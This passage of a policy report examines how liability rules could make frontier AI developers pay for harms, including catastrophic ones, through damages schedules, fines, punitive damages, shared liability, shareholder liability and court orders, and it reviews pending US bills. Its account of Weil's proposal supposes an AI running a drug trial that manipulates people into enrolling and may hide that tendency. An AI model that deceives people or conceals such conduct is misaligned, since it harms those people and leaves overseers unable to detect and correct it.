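| First AI catastrophe bonds, shared by five developers | Up to $500m | 0.3% |
| The insurance duty Trout recommends | $2bn | 1.1% |
| The nuclear scheme, for one large reactor | $16.3bn | 9% |
| The most that Trout thinks insurers might cover | $20bn | 11% |

A bill in the Illinois General Assembly, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would free a developer from liability for critical harms it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A liability policy pays only what the developer owes, so even a $500 billion policy would pay nothing to victims of an accident for which the bill had removed liability.

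## Changing the damages or who owes them

Insurance and bonds provide more money to pay the damages a developer already owes. Lawmakers could instead change the amount owed or make someone else share it. A court can also order the developer to change its conduct.

### Why a lower rate can deter better

At damages of $150,000 per work, a firm worth $183 billion owes its entire value after copying 1.22 million works. At $3,000 per work, roughly what Anthropic paid, it would owe that much only after copying 61 million works. Until then, each additional million works would cost it another $3 billion, compared with $20 million to buy and scan a million books at $20 each.

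Claimants might be able to collect much less than the firm is worth, but the comparison would come out the same way. If they could collect at most $15 billion, a firm that copied five million books would lose that full amount whether damages were $3,000 or $150,000 a book. At $150,000, the first 100,000 books would reach the limit, so the other 4.9 million would add nothing to what the firm paid. At $3,000, they would add $14.7 billion.

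The lower rate weakens the deterrent against small-scale copying. Damages for copying 10,000 works would be $30 million instead of $1.5 billion. If the firm thought it had only a one-in-200 chance of paying $3,000 a work, its expected cost would be $15 a work, which is less than the price of buying and scanning the book.

A good rate therefore has a floor and a ceiling. Let *h* be the harm per violation and *N* the number of violations the firm could commit. With *q* and *W* as before, the rate should satisfy

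*h* / *q* ≤ rate ≤ *W* / *N*

If each copied book does $20 of harm and the firm has a 10% chance of paying, damages must be at least $200 per book for the expected payment to cover the harm. If the firm could copy five million books and has $15 billion to lose, it could not pay the full total at any rate above $3,000 per book, so any rate from $200 to $3,000 works. If the harm is instead a lost licence fee of $5,000 per book, the minimum rises to $50,000 and no rate works. The total harm would be $25 billion, more than the firm could pay, so the firm is in case B and a new damages schedule can't help.

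### Steps for fault, number and turnover

Copyright law already scales damages with fault, from $200 a work for an innocent infringer to $150,000 for a willful one. This protects a developer that made an honest mistake. But a developer that knows it is infringing faces the top rate for every book, so marginal deterrence still disappears.

A statute could reduce the damages per work as the number of works grows, charging, for example, $30,000 each for the first thousand works and $3,000 for each one after that. This would keep a strong threat against small infringers, and large ones would still owe more for every extra book. It would look like a bulk discount, though, and opponents would cite Judge Alsup's remark that a company shouldn't be able to protect itself by copying more.

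Illinois changed how it counts violations of its biometric law. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court held that the burger chain White Castle broke the law every time it scanned an employee's finger without proper consent, not just the first time. The company estimated that damages for about 9,500 workers could exceed $17 billion. In 2024 the legislature limited each person to one recovery, which would cut a claim like that to between $9.5 million and $47.5 million. Damages now rise with the number of employees scanned without proper consent, but not with repeat scans of the same finger.

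Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more. Based on 2025 revenue, the maximum would be about $390 million for OpenAI, which took in about $13 billion, and about $6 billion for Meta, which took in $201 billion. For Anthropic, it would be about $2 billion, based on a year of revenue at its third-quarter pace.

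These fines are very unlikely to ruin a company, and they grow with its revenue. They are weakest against young firms. Anthropic had almost no revenue when it copied five million books in 2021, so its maximum fine would have been €15 million, far less than the $100 million that buying the books might have cost.

A regulator can impose a fine before an accident, so turnover fines could also matter in case B. The developer with $200 billion gains a net $1.4 billion by skipping the $3 billion safety programme. If the rules required the programme, a $2 billion fine would deter the developer from skipping it as long as the regulator caught the violation at least seven times in ten. A $390 million fine would be too small even if the regulator caught every violation. Regulators may also set fines well below the maximum. Europe's €1.2 billion privacy fine on Meta in 2023, a record at the time, was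 about 1% of the company's revenue, although the law allowed up to 4%.

### Charging small accidents for the risk of large ones

A developer that might cause a $500 billion accident may first cause smaller ones that it can pay for. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts use those smaller cases to charge the developer for the larger risk.

Weil imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial, can't find enough volunteers, and manipulates people into joining. Some suffer side effects and sue. Compensatory damages would cover only their injuries, but the case also shows that the system deceives people when nobody intended it to. A more capable system might hide that tendency until it could do far more damage. He would add punitive damages for the uninsurable risk that the developer took. According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive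 Damages*, the aim is for developers to expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause.

In the $500 billion example, suppose the same $3 billion programme also cuts the chance of a $1 billion accident from 10% to 2%. The programme already saves the developer $1.6 billion, because the larger accident could cost it its $200 billion. Each $1 billion of damages for the smaller accident adds $80 million to that saving.

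| Damages for the $1bn accident | Punitive damages as a multiple of compensation | What the programme saves the developer | Does it buy the programme? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1bn | 0 | $1.68bn | No |
| $10bn | 9 | $2.4bn | No |
| $17.5bn | 16.5 | $3.0bn | Just |
| $31bn | 30 | $4.08bn | Yes |

The last row shows the full version of Weil's idea. Victims of the large accident could not collect $300 billion of their losses, and at a 1% chance that is an expected loss of $3 billion. Recovering this through small accidents, which have a 10% chance of happening, takes $30 billion in extra damages for each one. The programme then saves the developer exactly as much as it saves everyone together.

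Weil also wants strict liability. He points out that in a negligence case over a car crash, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger. Similarly, a court would be unlikely to ask whether a developer should have released the model at all. He made this argument to Anthropic after it said in a 2024 letter about a California safety bill that it preferred deterrence to enforcement before any harm. He added that liability only for actual catastrophes can't deter the ones too large to pay for.

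The proposal depends on small accidents, which serve as warnings, being much more common than large ones. Weil says that with 1,000 warnings per catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harm 1,000 times larger than the most a firm could insure, but with ten they probably can't motivate a developer to prevent the worst cases. The example has ten, so punitive damages could cover about $2 trillion of uncollectible harm for a developer with $200 billion. Covering a pandemic that cost $16 trillion would take about 80 warnings per catastrophe. Where warnings are rare, Weil suggests that governments might have to approve models before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with drugs.

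In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court threw out a $145 million punitive award to a couple who had received $1 million in compensation from their insurer. It said few awards of ten times compensation or more would satisfy constitutional due process. Punitive damages of nine times compensation would not be enough to make the developer buy the programme, but they would be if the smaller accident did $1.75 billion of harm.

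Courts may also consider harm that could have happened. In 1993 the Supreme Court upheld a $10 million punitive award on $19,000 of actual damages in *TXO v. Alliance Resources*, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim millions. *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) limits how much this helps Weil, because the Court explained there that the potential harm has to be harm to the plaintiff. Most of the people a $500 billion accident would hurt would not be plaintiffs in a lawsuit over a small one.

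A legislature could probably do better than a jury. Under the 1919 railway case, lawmakers may set a penalty to fit the public wrong, even at 114 times the loss. A statute that set charges for specified warning accidents would have a stronger claim to that leniency than a jury's award. It would also avoid the rule in most states that punitive damages require malice or something close to it. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that state courts could drop that requirement themselves.

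**Suppressing the warnings.** Suppose the developer could buy a $100 million filter that prevents most small accidents but not the catastrophe. With damages of $17.5 billion, the filter saves $1.4 billion, so the developer buys it. If the full programme would then cut the remaining 2% chance of a small accident to 0.4%, it would save only $1.88 billion, which is less than it costs, so the developer skips it. The catastrophe is as likely as before, but there are now two small accidents to warn of each catastrophe, instead of ten.

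Weil replies that courts should award these punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest way of preventing the small harm would also have reduced the large risk. This limit removes the developer's reason to buy the filter just to escape punitive damages. But it also removes the punitive damages wherever such a filter exists, so the developer again saves $1.68 billion.

The rule would also be hard for judges to apply, because they would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen and decide how closely a small accident was related to it. Weil wants safety researchers to work on methods for this. A developer facing $17.5 billion in damages for a $1 billion accident also has a strong reason to conceal it. Eastland reports that after Anthropic disclosed a breach in October 2026, the Trump administration's AI task force told developers to report incidents immediately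 but did not specify what would happen to those that didn't.

### Making rivals pay the rest

Friedman would make the other frontier developers pay whatever the responsible one can't, an arrangement he calls shared residual liability. He models it on the state guaranty funds that cover policyholders when an insurer fails.

Suppose five developers each have $200 billion, and each has a 1% chance of causing the $500 billion accident. If one of them does, it pays its $200 billion and the other four pay $75 billion each, so the victims recover everything. The responsible developer still can't lose more than $200 billion, so its own incentive to take care hasn't changed, and acting alone it skips the programme.

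Shared liability makes an agreement more valuable. If all five developers agree to buy the programme, each spends $3 billion and saves $4 billion: $1.6 billion on its own accident and $600 million on each of its four rivals' accidents. Without shared liability, the same agreement would save each of them only $1.6 billion, so none would sign. An agreement would also reduce the fear of losing a race, since all five would bear the cost and delay.

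A developer that signed and then secretly skipped the programme would be $1.4 billion better off, so the developers would have to check on each other. Friedman thinks they are well placed to do so, because they know the technology better than a regulator does. He also expects them to develop and share tools for controlling AI systems. Weil says ordinary liability can't bring about safety research, because a developer that pays for it can't keep the benefit to itself.

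Sharing the debt could also lead rivals to protect each other. A developer that learned of a competitor's accident would owe money if the victims proved their case, so it might prefer that they fail. Safety meetings could turn into discussions of prices or of how to keep newcomers out. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would survive antitrust law, but suggests the statute include an exemption to remove any doubt. The subscribers' suit over the September 2026 slowdown shows why developers would want an exemption, but Congress might not grant one.

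Friedman would set each firm's share by its riskiness, using computing power, number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) and revenue from AI. The shorter version of his proposal follows the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which charges banks according to their riskiness to insure their deposits. But his inputs measure a developer's size, not how careful it is. A developer that ran the $3 billion programme would owe the same share as one of the same size that didn't. The flat fees for reactors and fuel tanks have the same defect.

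To limit moral hazard, he would have the rivals pay only after the responsible firm had run out of money. He also sees a case for treating their payments as loans, and for starting them earlier if the firm's collapse would hand its researchers and models to someone more reckless.

The record of guaranty funds is not encouraging. *Guaranty Funds and Risk-Taking* (Lee, Mayers and Smith, 1997) found that property insurers owned by shareholders chose riskier investments after their states set up such funds, while mutuals did not. This was probably in part because policyholders stopped caring whether their insurer was sound. Less scrutiny would be lost with AI developers, because the strangers an AI system might hurt were never watching its developer. But the study also gives little sign that insurers restrained each other's risk-taking.

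Five developers with $200 billion each could together cover about 6% of the damages from a $16 trillion pandemic. Even a $500 billion accident might cut the value of every AI company at once, just when the responsible developer had spent its $200 billion and the other four owed $75 billion each.

### Making shareholders pay

*Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (Hansmann and Kraakman, 1991) proposes that shareholders cover the damages the company can't pay, each in proportion to their holding. In the $500 billion accident, an investor with 1% of the developer would owe $3 billion of the $300 billion shortfall. The owners together would then have the full $500 billion at stake, so the programme would save them $4 billion and they would want the company to buy it.

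This repair comes closest to removing the problem in case B. The sums could be feasible for a very valuable company. Anthropic's flotation price of $83 implies about 18 billion shares, so a $300 billion shortfall would be about $17 a share.

Shareholders' obvious response is to sell before they owe anything. Hansmann and Kraakman would therefore charge whoever held the shares when the claims were filed or when managers realised that claims were very likely, whichever came first. Joseph Grundfest, a law professor and former securities regulator, answered in 1992 that risky shares would end up with holders whom American courts can't reach. Collecting $17 a share from millions of small investors would also be slow, and a developer might reincorporate in a state that kept limited liability.

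There is some good evidence that this kind of exposure changes behaviour. Until the 1930s, shareholders in many American banks could lose more than they had invested if the bank failed. *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues) compared about 4,200 state banks of similar size in neighbouring states during the Great Depression. Banks whose shareholders had only limited liability were 29% more likely to get into distress. Bank shareholders at the time were often local people who could keep an eye on their bank. A pension fund with a very small stake in Anthropic can't do that, though Google and Amazon could.

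Coffee's remedy for the deterrence trap was the equity fine, in which the company issues new shares to the victims or the state instead of paying cash. The fine dilutes the stakes of existing owners, including managers who hold shares and options, but leaves the company with the money it needs to pay staff and suppliers.

In September 2025, Anthropic could have paid its $72.4 billion maximum penalty with shares worth about 40% of the company, but not with cash. An equity fine is most useful in case A. It adds much less in case B, because the shares are worth little after a ruinous accident and creditors can usually take the company in bankruptcy anyway. American courts have no general power to impose equity fines, so the examples come from settlements and bankruptcy plans. The main drawback, as Clearview's settlement shows, is that the victims now profit when the company does.

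### Ordering the developer to change

If a judge orders a developer to keep a shutdown system running, a company with $1 billion has the same duty to obey as one with $200 billion. The judge can fine a company for each day it disobeys and jail executives who defy the order. Bankruptcy doesn't necessarily end the duty. Apex Oil's successor, for example, still had to clean up the company's old site after bankruptcy.

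An order can also take away what the company gained. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app, delete the facial recognition models it had built with its users' pictures. Losing a leading model would hurt a frontier developer in a way that a fine might not. The Anthropic settlement did not require the company to delete any of its models.

Getting a court order before anyone is hurt is difficult. A private plaintiff in federal court usually has to show an imminent injury that money couldn't repair, and a 1% risk to everybody is hard to present that way. States have more freedom under their consumer laws.

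Somebody then has to check that the company obeys the order. When a court appointed a monitor for Apple after a price-fixing case over e-books, he charged $1,100 an hour and billed about $138,000 for his first two weeks, a trivial amount for a large company. Fifty specialists at $1 million a year each would cost $50 million, less than 2% of the $3 billion programme. Finding qualified people would be harder than paying them. The judge would depend on the monitor to say whether a test was any good, and the order might describe a model that the developer had already replaced.

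Supervision can also fail badly. Pacific Gas and Electric was on criminal probation from 2017 to 2022 over a fatal gas explosion. It had a monitor, and Judge William Alsup, who later certified the class against Anthropic, closely watched its power lines. In that time its equipment started at least 31 wildfires, including the one that destroyed Paradise, and 113 people died. When the probation ended, Alsup wrote that the company remained "a continuing menace to California". Nobody knows how many fires there would have been without his supervision.

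### The repairs side by side

| Repair | Case it helps | What someone must know | Main legal obstacle | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower or stepped rates | A | Harm per violation and the chance of paying | Legislators must rewrite each statute | Arithmetic; nobody has measured the effect in Illinois |
| Fines tied to turnover | A, and B if they come before the accident | Whether the firm broke a rule | No American equivalent for frontier models | European privacy fines, usually well below the maximum |
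| Punitive damages for warning accidents | B | The odds of a disaster that didn't happen | Limits on ratios and on harm to strangers | None |
| Shared residual liability | B | How risky each developer is | Antitrust law | Guaranty funds, after which insurers took more risk |
| Shareholder liability | B | Who held the shares, and when | State company law; holders abroad | Depression-era banks |
| Equity fine | A, when cash is short | What the company is worth | Courts have no general power to impose one | Clearview's settlement |
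| Court orders | A and B | The right precaution, and whether the firm takes it | Proving an imminent injury | Mixed: Apex Oil and Pacific Gas and Electric |
| Compulsory insurance | B | How careful the developer is | Needs a new law and willing insurers | Michigan's fuel tanks |
| Bonds and deposits | B, if the firm can forfeit them for neglect | Whether the firm took the precaution | Needs a new law | Texas oil wells |
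| Public cover with a risk-based fee | B | Experts' estimates of each developer's risk | Needs a new law | None for a fee that follows risk |

Of the repairs for case B, shareholder liability and insurance have the best evidence. Punitive damages for warning accidents have the least evidence and need the most information.

### Where the American bills stand

As of early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the several proposals before it on developers' liability. Eastland reports that senior figures around the Trump administration, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, have argued that existing liability law would work better than new rules. The legal experts Eastland cites doubted that existing law was strong enough to cover harm done by AI agents. Weil (2026) agrees with them in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*.

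The broadest proposal treats AI systems as products. *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), from Sen. Josh Hawley's office, announced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue over a harmful AI system as they would over a defective toy car. The act would apply to every suit filed after it became law, even over earlier harm, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section*. Covering earlier harm can help victims, but it can't deter conduct that has already happened. A March 2026 discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, would impose a duty of care on developers and on the businesses that deploy their systems, as Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) explains.

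Newer proposals respond to the hacking incidents of 2026. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make both developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, in criminal as well as civil courts (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Criminal liability matters because a prison sentence doesn't depend on what the company can pay. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) rates it above its two main rivals, but notes that most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

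Almost all of these changes would raise *q*, the chance that a developer has to pay, but not *W*, the amount it could pay. Raising *q* helps when the developer could pay for the harm in full. If claimants now succeed half the time, a law that made them succeed every time would double the developer's incentive to prevent a $1 billion accident, bringing it to the right level. In the $500 billion example, the same law would raise the programme's value to the developer from $800 million to $1.6 billion, but the developer would still skip it.

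The Future of Life Institute's model bill would do more to help aggregated litigation. It would allow class actions, ban forced arbitration, and give victims six years to sue after discovering an injury. The ban matters because many consumer contracts require people to arbitrate disputes individually, and since 2011 the Supreme Court has let companies use such clauses to block class actions. The bill would also void contracts that require others to reimburse a developer for its liability.

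California, New York and Illinois have instead enacted frontier AI laws that centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* reports that OpenAI supports a separate Illinois bill that would shield developers from liability for catastrophes, and that the bill had reached a Senate committee by February.

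Congressional committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.
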